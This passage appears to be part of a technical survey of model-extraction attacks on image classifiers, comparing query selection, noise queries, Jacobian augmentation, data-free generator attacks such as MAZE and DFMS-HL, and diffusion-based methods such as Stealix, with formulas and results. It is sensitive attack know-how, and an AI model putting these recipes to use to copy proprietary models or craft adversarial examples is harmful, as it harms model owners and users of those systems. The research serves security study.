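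These figures leave out the queries used in the search. In the CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues scored each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories with 50 images, which took 50,000 queries, not counting the altered versions. An attacker could train on all of those answers, so the fair comparison would be with a copy trained on at least 50,000 random images. The search is more useful for learning about the victim. Applied to an undocumented model from a public repository, it matched 991 of the model's 1,000 classes to single ImageNet categories, which strongly suggested that the model was an ImageNet classifier.

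The method finds nothing if the collection has no similar images. ImageNet, for instance, has no X-rays. A model's owner can also make the results misleading. Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 500 extra CIFAR-10 pictures per class, pairing the digit 0 with aeroplanes. The classifier was still 99.2% accurate on digits, but the search identified its class for 0 as aircraft.

### Training on the images left behind

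The attacker can also train on the unsent images, which make up most of the collection, by guessing their labels. Jindal and colleagues did this with images on which all five networks agreed with at least 90% confidence. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.5% for CIFAR-10 but fell from 62.8% to 60.8% for the 256 object classes. They suspect the confident guesses came mostly from a few of those classes, so the networks lost some of what they had learned about the rest.

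QueryWise, a 2025 attack by Raj and colleagues, also trains the copy on images that were never sent to the victim. In their experiments on the gallbladder cancer classifier, the attack first trains a separate model on the victim's 5,000 labels. This model and a second one, whose weights are the copy's weights averaged over time, then estimate probabilities for the remaining ultrasound frames. The copy learns from the victim's labels and from the estimates for frames on which the first model is over 95% confident.

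| Selection | Accuracy, queried images only | Agreement, queried images only | Accuracy, with unsent images | Agreement, with unsent images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.4% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 74.6% |
| K-center | 71.3% | 68.9% | 73.0% | 80.3% |

K-center selection by itself raised accuracy but lowered agreement. The percentages imply a test set of about 122 images, so accuracy rose by six images and agreement fell by three, too few to show that either change is real. The rise in agreement from 68.9% to 80.3% amounts to 14 images and is harder to attribute to chance. Unsent images may therefore help this attacker more than careful selection does, though one small test set isn't enough to confirm it.

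### When does selection pay?

A selection strategy that relies on the copy's predictions needs a reasonably good copy first, so it may be less useful when queries are scarce. Oliynyk and colleagues tested ActiveThief's approach on 45,000 generated images, with top-1 labels from three CIFAR-10 victims. The table shows how many points of accuracy selection added or removed compared with random choice.

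| Queries | Small network | ResNet-34, from scratch | ResNet-34, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.6 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| 5,000 | −0.5 | +3.3 | −2.1 |
| 10,000 | +3.6 | +4.8 | +4.9 |
| 20,000 | +1.3 | +2.6 | +4.5 |

Selection helped against all three victims only with budgets of 10,000 queries or more. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that with smaller budgets the seed is too small for the copy to learn which images are valuable. Some of the larger gains may be due to chance, because the random baseline for the pretrained victim fell from 72.0% at 5,000 queries to 69.0% at 20,000. The best result at 10,000 queries was 78.5% accuracy, in the attack on the victim trained from scratch.

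Selection can work with far fewer queries if it doesn't depend on the copy. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) reports attacks with 10 to 100 queries on models that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. The attacker clusters the nodes using features from a separate encoder, which needs no answers from the victim, then uses the clusters to choose varied queries. This beat random selection on every dataset, and its advantage grew as the query limit shrank. The same idea could work for photographs, since public image models supply similar features. *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation* (Hondru and Ionescu, 2023) also aims to use very few queries, through active learning with generated images.

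Selection helps most when the collection contains a few useful images among many useless ones, as in the mixed pool of Knockoff Nets, but it can't add variety that the collection lacks. When Pal and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images as the thief dataset, agreement was consistently lower than with the more diverse ImageNet.

Strategies that use the victim's answers also need those answers to distinguish useful images from useless ones, which the eye-disease victim's answers in Knockoff Nets did not do.

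## How are synthetic queries made without a ready-made image generator?

An attacker without suitable photographs can make images to send instead, even without a generator already trained on photographs. The simplest images are random pixels. The attacker can also alter a few real images, or train a small image generator during the attack, using the victim model's answers to work out which images are useful.

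### Random noise

As a baseline for ActiveThief, Pal and colleagues sent each victim model 100,000 noise images, in which every pixel value was equally likely, and received top-1 labels. The copies agreed with the victims on 20.56% of test images for handwritten digits, 10.62% for CIFAR-10 and 45.53% for traffic signs. Agreement was between 85% and 99% when the queries were ImageNet photographs.

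Many of the victim models' labels were rarely assigned to noise images, so the copies could not learn those classes. The same happened in the Copycat study's test with random pixels.

Two other groups also tested noise, but with full probability vectors. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) used uniform noise, as Pal and colleagues did, while Truong and colleagues drew pixel values from a normal distribution.

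| Task | Classes | Uniform noise, top-1 labels (agreement) | Uniform noise, probability vectors (accuracy) | Normal noise, probability vectors (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 20.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10 | not tested | 37.6% | not tested |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | not tested | 77.7% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
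| Traffic signs | 43 | 45.5% | 18.6% | not tested |

Noise worked surprisingly well for house numbers. Truong and colleagues suggest that recognising digits is simple enough for a copy to learn from random inputs. Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because handwritten digits are at least as simple and gave only 20.6% agreement. The top-1 labels may account for part of the gap.

On CIFAR-10, all three copies did no better than guessing. Yet Frank and Davis's student reached 69.2% on the same task with noise images balanced across the classes and up to 20 million answers. An attacker can therefore learn something about a CIFAR-10 classifier from noise, but probably only with an enormous number of queries.

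### Altered copies of a few real images

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted to fool a classifier that returned only top-1 labels. They planned to train a copy, use it to build adversarial examples, and try those on the original classifier. Copies trained on Gaussian noise queries did not learn, so they started from a small set of real images and altered them to make queries.

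Their method is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian of the copy is a table of derivatives. For each class and each pixel, it gives the change in the copy's score for that class when the pixel becomes slightly brighter. The attack repeats four steps:

1. The attacker sends the current images to the victim and records the labels.
2. The attacker trains the copy on these labelled images.
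3. For each image x with label y, the attacker makes a new image by shifting every pixel a fixed distance λ:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∂C_y(x) / ∂x)

4. The attacker adds the new images to the set and returns to step 1.

C_y(x) is the copy's score for the label the victim gave the image. Papernot and colleagues used λ = 0.1 with pixel values between 0 and 1, so each pixel became lighter or darker by a tenth of the full range. The shift follows directions in which the copy's score changes quickly. The researchers expected the copy to need more examples in those directions to reproduce the victim's decision boundaries.

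Every round doubles the number of images. If the attacker starts with n images, there are n · 2^ρ after ρ rounds, so 100 images become 6,400 after six. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues proposed doubling the set only for the first σ rounds, then altering κ randomly chosen images per round:

total queries = n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

With 100 starting images, three doubling rounds and three further rounds of 400 images, the total is 2,000 instead of 6,400.

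The main test was against a handwritten-digit classifier that the researchers had trained through a commercial service, MetaMind, and could not inspect. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. Starting from 150 images from the MNIST test set, the copy improved from 24.86% to 81.20% accuracy in six rounds. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, it improved from 18.70% to 67.00%.

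These are poor copies for such an easy task, but the adversarial examples built with them usually fooled the victim. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the examples built with the first copy and 78.72% of those built with the second. In a similar test on traffic signs, adversarial examples from a copy with 60.12% accuracy worked about as well as, or better than, those from copies with 71.42% accuracy. A copy's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how well its adversarial examples will fool the victim.

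Augmentation produced inaccurate copies when Kariyappa and colleagues tested it. Starting with 100 in-domain images and running six rounds of augmentation, they got copies with accuracies of 62.7% for clothing, 25.1% for CIFAR-10, 17.2% for house numbers and 12.8% for traffic signs. They attribute this partly to the altered images being too similar to the originals. The starting set for traffic signs was also very small, with about two images per class. Papernot and colleagues had reached 71.42% on traffic signs, starting with 1,000 images.

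Unrelated photographs may work better than augmentation even for building adversarial examples. Pal and colleagues found that adversarial examples from the augmentation copies fooled the victims 40.3% of the time for digits, 82.6% for CIFAR-10 and 84.8% for traffic signs. With copies trained on ImageNet pictures, the rates were 59.6%, 85.8% and 93.8% under the best selection strategies.

### Training a generator against the victim

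The attack in *Data-Free Model Extraction* starts with no images. Truong and colleagues train a generator and the copy together. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the copy learns to classify that image as the victim does. The generator is trained to produce images on which the copy and the victim disagree, since the copy has little to learn from images on which they already agree. As the copy improves on one kind of image, the generator has to produce other kinds.

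Write V for the victim, C for the copy and G for the generator. The objective is

min_C max_G E_z [ L(V(G(z)), C(G(z))) ]

where E_z is the average over the random inputs and L measures disagreement. The copy's training lowers this average and the generator's training raises it. The attack repeats two steps until it has used up the query budget:

1. The generator makes a batch of 256 images. The attacker estimates which changes to these images would increase the disagreement, and adjusts the generator accordingly.
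2. The generator makes five new batches, one after another. The attacker sends each to the victim and adjusts the copy to reduce the disagreement.

The second step is ordinary training. The first is harder because it needs the gradient of the disagreement, which shows how a small change in each of the generator's parameters would affect the disagreement. To calculate it, the attacker would have to trace the computation back through the victim, whose parameters are hidden.

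### Estimating a gradient with queries

The attacker can instead change an image slightly, query the victim again and measure how much the disagreement changes. Testing each of the generator's millions of parameters this way would take far too many queries, so Truong and colleagues estimate the gradient with respect to the image, which has only 3,072 values for a 32 × 32 pixel colour image. The attacker can then calculate exactly how the generator's parameters affect the image, because that step doesn't involve the victim.

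The estimate uses a method called forward differences:

∇L(x) ≈ (1/m) Σ_i d · [L(x + εu_i) − L(x)] / ε · u_i

Here d is the number of values in the image, each u_i is a random direction of length one, and the sum runs over m such directions. The step ε is tiny, 0.001 in these experiments. If a step along u_i increases the disagreement, the estimate points along u_i, and if the step reduces it, the estimate points the opposite way. (To keep the queries valid, the attack makes the step just before the generator's last operation, which squeezes all pixel values into the permitted range.)

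An image used to train the generator costs m + 1 queries, one for the image itself and one for each altered version. Truong and colleagues chose m = 1, which makes two. An image used to train the copy costs one query. Each cycle therefore costs

256 × (1 × 2 + 5 × 1) = 1,792 queries

A budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,000 cycles, and 71% of the queries train the copy directly. With m = 10, that share would fall to 31%.

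An estimate from one random direction is very rough. In 3,072 dimensions, its cosine similarity with the true gradient averages only about 0.014. But for a small enough step it never points the wrong way, and this matters most. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, the CIFAR-10 copy never exceeded 20% accuracy. With the correct sign, the attack needed 10 million queries to reach 85% using one direction per estimate and 20 million using ten, so many rough estimates worked better than fewer accurate ones.

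The measure of disagreement was also important. Distillation often uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities. Its gradient shrinks as the copy approaches the victim, so the generator gets less and less guidance. Truong and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the models' raw scores instead:

L = Σ_k |v_k − c_k|

The victim returns probabilities, not raw scores, but the attacker can recover the scores almost exactly by taking logarithms and subtracting their average:

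v_k ≈ log p_k − (1/K) Σ_j log p_j

For three species with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, this gives 1.22, 0.19 and −1.42. The method works because the raw scores of the tested victim models averaged very close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 88.1% accuracy with this method, 76.7% with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 73.2% with logarithms alone.

### How good are the copies?

The CIFAR-10 victim had 95.5% accuracy. With 20 million queries, the copy reached 88.1%, a relative accuracy of 0.92, and with 30 million it reached 89.9%. For house numbers, the copy reached 95.2% with two million queries, against the victim's 96.2%. The generated images for CIFAR-10 did not resemble the victim's training images.

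The CIFAR-10 result is much stronger evidence for the generator than the house-number result, because a copy trained on noise alone had learned nothing on CIFAR-10 but had reached 84.1% accuracy on house numbers.

Related photographs were still far more efficient. In a separate test against a CIFAR-10 victim, Truong and colleagues obtained a copy with 93.5% accuracy using at most 50,000 different pictures from CIFAR-100. But the generator did better than unsuitable real images. Photographs of house numbers produced a copy with 66.6% accuracy, and handwritten digits produced one with 37.2%.

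The attack may also need more queries than the stated query budgets, which leave out any queries spent on finding good settings. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can be sensitive to these settings. An attacker facing an unfamiliar victim might have to run the attack several times.

### MAZE and a disputed result

MAZE, developed at about the same time, also trains a generator to find disagreement, which it measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also estimates gradients with queries, using ten random directions. With batches of 128, each cycle takes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries, and Kariyappa and colleagues allowed 30 million queries in total.

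MAZE's main addition is experience replay. Because the generator's images change throughout the attack, the copy can get worse at classifying earlier ones. MAZE stores the images used to train the copy, along with the victim's outputs, and keeps retraining the copy on them. Replay requires no further queries and improved accuracy by 7.3% on average.

The table compares MAZE with the Knockoff attack, for which Kariyappa and colleagues used the real images named in the last column.

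| Task | Victim | MAZE | Knockoff | Images used for Knockoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 91.0% | 82.9% | 47.3% | Handwritten digits |
| House numbers | 95.3% | 94.3% | 92.8% | CIFAR-10 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 88.3% | 89.9% | CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 89.9% | 82.6% | CIFAR-100 |

Kariyappa and colleagues conclude that MAZE outperforms attacks that use real images. It did so on three of the four tasks, but it used 30 million queries, while the real-image attacks used collections of 50,000 or 60,000 images. Its largest lead was in copying a clothing classifier, where the competing copy was trained on images of handwritten digits, a particularly narrow choice.

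The CIFAR-10 result is also in doubt. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE from its description after its authors declined to share their code. They reached 91.1% for house numbers but only 45.6% for CIFAR-10. They used a different victim and 20 million queries, but these differences seem too small to explain the 44-point gap from the original CIFAR-10 result.

Kariyappa and colleagues also measured how much accuracy they lost by using rough gradients. With budgets of 1.25 million to 20 million queries, using the victim's true gradients instead improved accuracy by 3.8% on average. At 30 million queries, the difference was negligible.

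A few real images helped much more. In a variant called MAZE-PD, the attacker has 100 of the victim's training images. Another network learns to distinguish these from generated images, and the generator is trained to make images that this network classifies as real and on which the victim and the copy disagree. Some of the generated images resembled garments, traffic signs or cars.

| Task | Queries to reach 0.90 relative accuracy, no real images | With 100 training images |
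|---|---|---|
| Clothing | more than 30 million | 2.5 million |
| House numbers | 1.25 million | 0.675 million |
| Traffic signs | 30 million | 1.25 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million |

The final relative accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.0 on all four tasks. The same number of starting images had been nearly useless with Jacobian-based augmentation, so their benefit depends on how the attacker uses them and on being able to make millions of queries.

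### Attacks on victims that return only labels

Forward differences work poorly with top-1 labels. A tiny change to an image rarely changes its label, so the attacker usually gets the same label from both queries and learns nothing about the victim's gradient. Later attacks instead use the copy's gradients, which the attacker can calculate exactly without querying the victim.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, proposed an attack called DFMS-HL. Its generator first learns to imitate a set of example images. In the data-free version, these are 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds. The generator and the copy then take turns to train. A second network, the discriminator, keeps the generated images similar to the examples, and a diversity loss spreads them over the victim's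 classes:

diversity loss = Σ_k α_k log α_k

Here α_k is the copy's average probability for class k over a batch of images. With ten classes, the loss is 0 if the copy puts every image in one class with certainty, and reaches its minimum of −2.30 if the averages are equal. The generator is trained to lower this loss, which addresses the problem that makes noise a poor source of queries. Using this loss added about six points of accuracy in a test on CIFAR-10.

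With drawn shapes as example images and about eight million queries, the copy reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 95.6%. An earlier label-only attack had needed four billion queries to reach 50.2% against a similar victim. When Sanyal and colleagues replaced the shapes with photographs from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, the copy's accuracy rose to 92.1%, but with only ten of those classes it was 85.5%, so a more varied set of examples led to a better copy. Some of the photographs are also sent to the victim and used alongside generated images in the copy's initial training, so the gain may not come from the generator alone. With photographs as examples, the attack is no longer data-free.

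Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, needed no example images. They train two copies, C₁ and C₂, and a generator that looks for images on which the copies disagree. If the copies give different answers, at least one of them must differ from the victim. The triangle inequality makes this precise:

‖C₁(x) − C₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖C₁(x) − V(x)‖ + ‖C₂(x) − V(x)‖

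The two copies can never disagree with each other more than they disagree, in total, with the victim. Images on which the copies disagree are therefore certain to be useful, but the generator gets no signal from images on which both make the same mistake. Training the generator takes no queries, so each cycle needs only five sevenths as many queries as in the attack of Truong and colleagues.

The next table compares the two attacks. The budget was 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two million for the other tasks.

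| Task | Victim | One copy, probability vectors | Two copies, probability vectors | One copy, top-1 labels | Two copies, top-1 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 93.8% | 85.2% | 91.2% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| House numbers | 96.2% | 95.3% | 95.7% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.2% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 85.7% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 91.3% | 68.4% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 26.5% | 45.3% | 6.9% | 9.8% |

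The second copy helped most when the victim returned only labels. Beetham and colleagues measured accuracy on the average of the two copies' answers, which may explain part of the gain, since averaging often improves accuracy by itself. Their attack also worked when the attacker did not know how many classes the victim had. The copies added an output whenever a new label appeared, and reached 75.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from labels alone.

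Beetham and colleagues also ran DFMS-HL themselves and obtained 79.6% on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on CIFAR-100, whereas Sanyal and colleagues had reported 84.5% and 43.6%. These differences between two runs of the same attack are as large as many of the improvements reported for new attacks. Further training with the two-copy method raised Beetham and colleagues' results to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 36.4% on CIFAR-100.

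Copies made with generated queries are especially useful for building adversarial examples that fool the victim, which was Papernot and colleagues' purpose. Beetham and colleagues built adversarial examples with very small alterations, using a CIFAR-10 copy trained on probability vectors, and 91.0% of them fooled the victim. The figure was 55.0% when they instead used a model trained on the victim's own training data. They attribute the difference to the millions of queries, which bring the copy's gradients closer to the victim's.

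*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) combined several of these ideas by training the generator on disagreement, adding a diversity loss and using experience replay. Compared with earlier attacks, it improved accuracy by up to 3.42% on CIFAR-10 and 18.48% on CIFAR-100. It also reduced the average number of queries needed to match the best earlier accuracy by up to 64.95%. Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues later developed a version with several generators and balanced classes, called *CaBaGE*.

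*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) presents another label-only attack, which aims to copy a victim's resistance to adversarial examples as well as its accuracy. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, the attack generates images near the decision boundaries and reuses them so that it needs fewer queries. QUDA, also a label-only attack from 2023, uses reinforcement learning, according to the same survey.

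### More classes and smaller budgets

With generated images, a CIFAR-100 victim is much harder to copy than a CIFAR-10 victim. In the two-copy experiments, when the victim returned probability vectors, relative accuracy fell from 0.96 on CIFAR-10 to 0.58 on CIFAR-100. Beetham and colleagues attribute this to their generator's objective, which rewards confusing images but doesn't spread them across the classes.

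DFMS-HL spreads its images across the classes. With drawn shapes as examples and ten million queries, it reached 43.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 from labels alone, compared with the victim's 78.5%. When Sanyal and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs as examples instead, accuracy rose to 72.8%. The drawn shapes therefore seem to lack visual patterns that real photographs supply, which matters more when there are many classes to tell apart.

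The budgets are another obstacle. *DisGUIDE* puts the possible cost of 20 million queries at up to $100,000, which would defeat the purpose of copying a model. With small budgets, however, these attacks do not work at all. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) compares several of them with an attack that uses a ready-made generator. With 5,000 queries and probability vectors, the paper's appendix gives the following results for CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%:

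| Attack | Accuracy with 5,000 queries |
|---|---|
| MAZE | 10.7% |
| Data-Free Model Extraction | 10.8% |
| DFMS-HL | 11.4% |
| DisGUIDE | 13.4% |

These attacks had far too few queries to work. Each cycle takes 1,792 queries, so 5,000 queries would cover fewer than three of the roughly 11,000 cycles that Truong and colleagues used. The images from the two generators shown in the appendix still looked almost like random noise.

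On larger tasks, the same four attacks scored close to guessing, even with more queries. With 150,000 queries on CIFAR-100, they scored between 1.1% and 1.8%, compared with 1% for guessing. With 200,000 queries on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, they scored between 0.5% and 0.9%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. But 200,000 queries are only about 1% of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the Tiny ImageNet result doesn't rule out success with tens of millions.

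A generator with random weights produces pure noise, so the attacker has to use up queries before the generator makes anything useful. *DiMEx* (2026) calls this slow beginning a "cold start". It aims for budgets below 100,000 queries, but does so by starting from a pretrained diffusion model.

Some recent research on generators trained from scratch aims to make the attack more reliable. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reports that the copy's accuracy rises and falls during an attack, probably because the generated images keep changing. An attacker without real test images cannot tell when the copy is most accurate and may stop when its accuracy is low. The paper's attack, MetaDFME, trains the generator so that its images change less from one stage to the next. On handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it produced more accurate copies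 than the best earlier method, and their accuracy was steadier during the attack.

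## Can images from pretrained generators replace real ones?

A generator trained against the victim model has to use the victim's outputs to learn what images to produce, which can take millions of queries. A pretrained generator can already produce realistic images, so the attacker needs queries only to label them or to steer the generator towards the victim's classes.

Pretrained generators also produce ordinary image files, which use 256 brightness levels. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that rounding images to these levels lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Truong and colleagues' data-free attack from 87.4% to 76.4%. The attack estimates gradients from tiny changes to its images, and rounding can erase those changes.

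The attacker still has to get the generator to produce relevant images. Most attacks do this with the names of the victim model's classes, which providers usually publish. But an attacker who knows these names can also use them to search for real photographs. Generated images would be most useful for subjects with few public photographs, but a generator may have learned little about those subjects because there were so few photographs to train on.

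### Searching a generator for useful images

Early attacks of this kind did not use text. Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, used generative adversarial networks (GANs), generators that learn by trying to fool a second network that separates their images from real ones. The GANs had trained on images unrelated to the victim's task. The attack searches for lists of random numbers from which the GAN draws pictures that the victim confidently assigns to a chosen class:

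1. The attacker draws 30 random lists, generates their pictures and sends them to the victim, which returns probability vectors.
2. Each picture gets the score Σ_k (p_k − y_k)², where p_k is the victim's probability for class k, and y_k is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others.
3. The attacker keeps the ten lists with the lowest scores and replaces the rest with randomly altered copies of those ten.
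4. The search repeats up to ten times, or until a score falls below 0.02, which with ten classes means a confidence of roughly 87% to 90%.

The copy trains on the best pictures and the victim's outputs for them. The next table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 victim with 82.5% accuracy. The GANs were trained on CIFAR-100 pictures from classes that are not in CIFAR-10, and the Knockoff attack used the same pictures directly as queries.

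| CIFAR-100 classes available | Knockoff, real pictures | Black-Box Ripper |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 69.9% |

The search helped most when the real pictures were least varied. In another test, the victim recognised ten species of monkey with 77.4% accuracy, and the GAN had learned only human faces. The copy reached 57.3% accuracy with randomly generated faces and 69.4% with the search. With a GAN that drew cats and dogs, the figures were 65.0% and 71.6%. The useful images did not have to look like monkeys. One search ended with a cat among leaves and branches, which the victim classified as a squirrel monkey with 99.37% confidence.

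Bărbălău and colleagues did not try to limit queries. With their settings, a search that runs to the end takes about 230 queries to produce one training image, so 50,000 images could take up to 11.5 million queries.

### Prompts made from class names

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. Many are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by the prompt.

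Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, used a pretrained generator, a version of Stable Diffusion, instead of a dataset related to the victim's task. Their prompt for CIFAR-10 asked for a single object of the named class "in a realistic style, with a clear background". They discarded every picture that the victim did not assign to that class. They then gradually added noise to each remaining picture until the victim's label changed, and kept the noisy versions made before the change. Finally, they removed pictures for which the victim's probability vectors were unusual for their class.

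For comparison, they trained other copies on the victim's own training data, using the victim's design, and on random pixels labelled by the victim.

| Task | Victim | Copy, generated images | Copy, victim's training data | Copy, random pixels | Agreement, generated images | Agreement, victim's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 60.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
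| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 82.6% | 85.3% | 38.3% | 83.7% | 89.4% |
| Skin cancer | 92.3% | 90.1% | 90.7% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 92.8% |

On CIFAR-10, copies made with generated images scored within three points of those made with the real training data, a strong result for an attacker with no photographs. The skin-cancer result is weaker evidence of the generator's value, because random pixels already gave 82.3% on this two-class task. The attack also worked on two text classifiers, using queries written by GPT-4. Those copies reached 87.2% on news topics and 80.6% on film reviews, compared with 90.4% and 85.5% when the queries came from the victims' training data.

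The paper gives no query totals, but its image counts imply large ones. For CIFAR-10, the method sends the victim 250 generated images and 6,000 noisy versions per class, which makes at least 62,500 queries, not counting discarded images. In a test without the noisy versions, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 67.2%.

Ye and colleagues also wanted to test their copy on data the generator could not have seen. They made a new dataset of cats, dogs and birds from ten videos, some of which they filmed themselves, and the copy reached 86.1% accuracy on it. The generator had already seen other images of these animals, even if these frames were new to it. The paper doesn't report the victim's accuracy on this dataset either, so the copy's relative accuracy is unknown.

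### How much comes from the victim?

In the attack of Ye and colleagues, the victim mainly filters the generated images. The attacker discards any image that the victim assigns to a class other than the one in the prompt, so the copy never trains on images where the victim's label differs from the prompt's. This may be why the generated images trail the real data by more in agreement with the victim than in accuracy. The gaps are 5.7 points in agreement and 2.7 in accuracy for CIFAR-10, and 3.6 and 0.6 for skin cancer.

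An attacker can skip the victim and train on the generated pictures with the class names as labels. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* reports results for this approach, using 200,000 pictures per dataset and prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The CIFAR-10 model reached 80.6% accuracy without any queries. With 5,000 queries and top-1 labels, it reached about 81.5%, so almost all of that accuracy came from the generator. With 200,000 queries, it reached 87.9%, while the victim scored about 93%.

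Querying the victim helped more when it returned probability vectors, which raised the result at 5,000 queries to 88.8%. It also helped more when there were more classes. On CIFAR-100, the model reached 45.5% without queries, 60.5% with 150,000 top-1 labels and 72.3% with the same number of probability vectors.

Zhuang and colleagues ran a similar check with far fewer images, 500 per class, generated by imitating one real example of each class. Labels from the victim raised accuracy from 29.9% to 59.0% for satellite images and from 18.9% to 26.7% for CIFAR-10. When a generator imitates a blurred satellite image, it often produces something other than the intended class, so the victim's labels correct many mistakes. Studies that omit a no-query baseline can make an attack look more effective than it is, especially for everyday subjects.

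### Refining prompts with the victim's answers

Class names can make poor prompts. "Residential", one of the ten classes in the satellite task, doesn't specify houses seen from above. Zhuang and colleagues designed their attack, Stealix, for an attacker who has one real picture of each class but no class names and no skill in writing prompts. The victim returns only top-1 labels.

Stealix relies on a second pretrained model that turns both text and pictures into lists of numbers, so that a program can measure how well a prompt matches a picture. For each class, the attack repeats three steps:

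1. It adjusts a random prompt to match the real picture and a generated picture that the victim put in the right class, and to avoid matching one that the victim put in another class. (In the first round, only the real picture is available.)
2. It generates ten pictures from the prompt and sends them to the victim. The share that the victim assigns to the intended class is the prompt's consistency.
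3. It recombines the sets of pictures behind the most consistent prompts, swaps some pictures at random, and uses the new sets to write the next prompts.

The loss for each picture x in the first step is

loss = 1 − cos(x, prompt) if the victim assigns x to the intended class

loss = max(0, cos(x, prompt)) otherwise

where cos is the cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers. In one case, the example for the class "person" also showed a large dog. The first prompt included "beagle" and "collie", and none of its ten pictures counted as a person. After Stealix used a failed picture as a negative example, the dog words disappeared and all ten pictures passed. Most of the prompts are strings of words that make little sense to people.

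The table gives the copies' accuracy with 500 queries per class. PASCAL contains everyday photographs labelled by their largest object, and DomainNet mixes photographs, paintings and sketches.

| Source of queries | Satellite images | PASCAL | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's accuracy | 98.2% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 83.9% |
| Victim's training data | 95.6% | 34.6% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
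| Unrelated real images | 40.1% | 22.3% | 24.4% | 39.3% |
| Class-name prompt and one real picture | 51.2% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| Stealix | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

Stealix was clearly the best of the attacks without access to the victim's training data. On PASCAL, its copy also beat the one trained on that data, but only because PASCAL has about 73 training images per class, so the other copy had far fewer examples. The unrelated images were a weak baseline because they were satellite images for the CIFAR-10 victim and CIFAR-10 images for the others, both less varied than the ImageNet photographs used in most Knockoff experiments.

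To test whether a person could write better prompts, the Stealix paper used a vision-language model as a stand-in, which described each satellite example given its class name. The copy trained on images from these prompts reached 55.2% accuracy. The victim assigned only 8.8% of the images generated from "an aerial view of a residential area" to the residential class, compared with 71.0% of Stealix's images for that class.

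Zhuang and colleagues also copied a publicly available sexual-content classifier that had been trained on private data. On a test set of 200 pictures, the victim scored 92.0% and the Stealix copy 73.0%. With two equally common classes, the chance-corrected ratio is only 0.55, although they describe the result as effectively replicating the victim. A copy trained on images from class-name prompts did no better than guessing because those prompts failed to produce explicit pictures.

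### Variety and the gap to real data

Generated pictures that the victim recognises easily can still be poor training data for a copy. On CIFAR-10, the victim recognised pictures from class-name prompts about as consistently as those from Stealix, but the copy scored 27.4% with the class-name prompts and 49.6% with Stealix. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, which they measured as the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones. On CIFAR-10, this share was 0.40 for the class-name prompts and 0.76 for Stealix; on PASCAL, it was 0.07 and 0.30.

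Generating more pictures isn't enough if they all resemble each other. Hondru and Ionescu proposed generating thousands of pictures per class, having the victim model label some of them, and guessing the labels of the rest from their nearest neighbours. When Zhuang and colleagues ran that attack with 5,000 pictures per class, it did worse on three of the four tasks than using plain class names as prompts. However, Zhuang and colleagues had little reason to tune a rival method.

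A language model can also add variety by writing the prompts. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) used one to vary the subject, background, angle, lighting and style for each class name. The victims were large pretrained transformers adapted with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The copies also used LoRA, starting from either the same pretrained model or a different one. Each attack used 10,000 queries.

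| Task | Victim | Knockoff, same start | Generated images, same start | Knockoff, different start | Generated images, different start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.1% | 71.0% | 75.4% | 6.8% | 45.7% |
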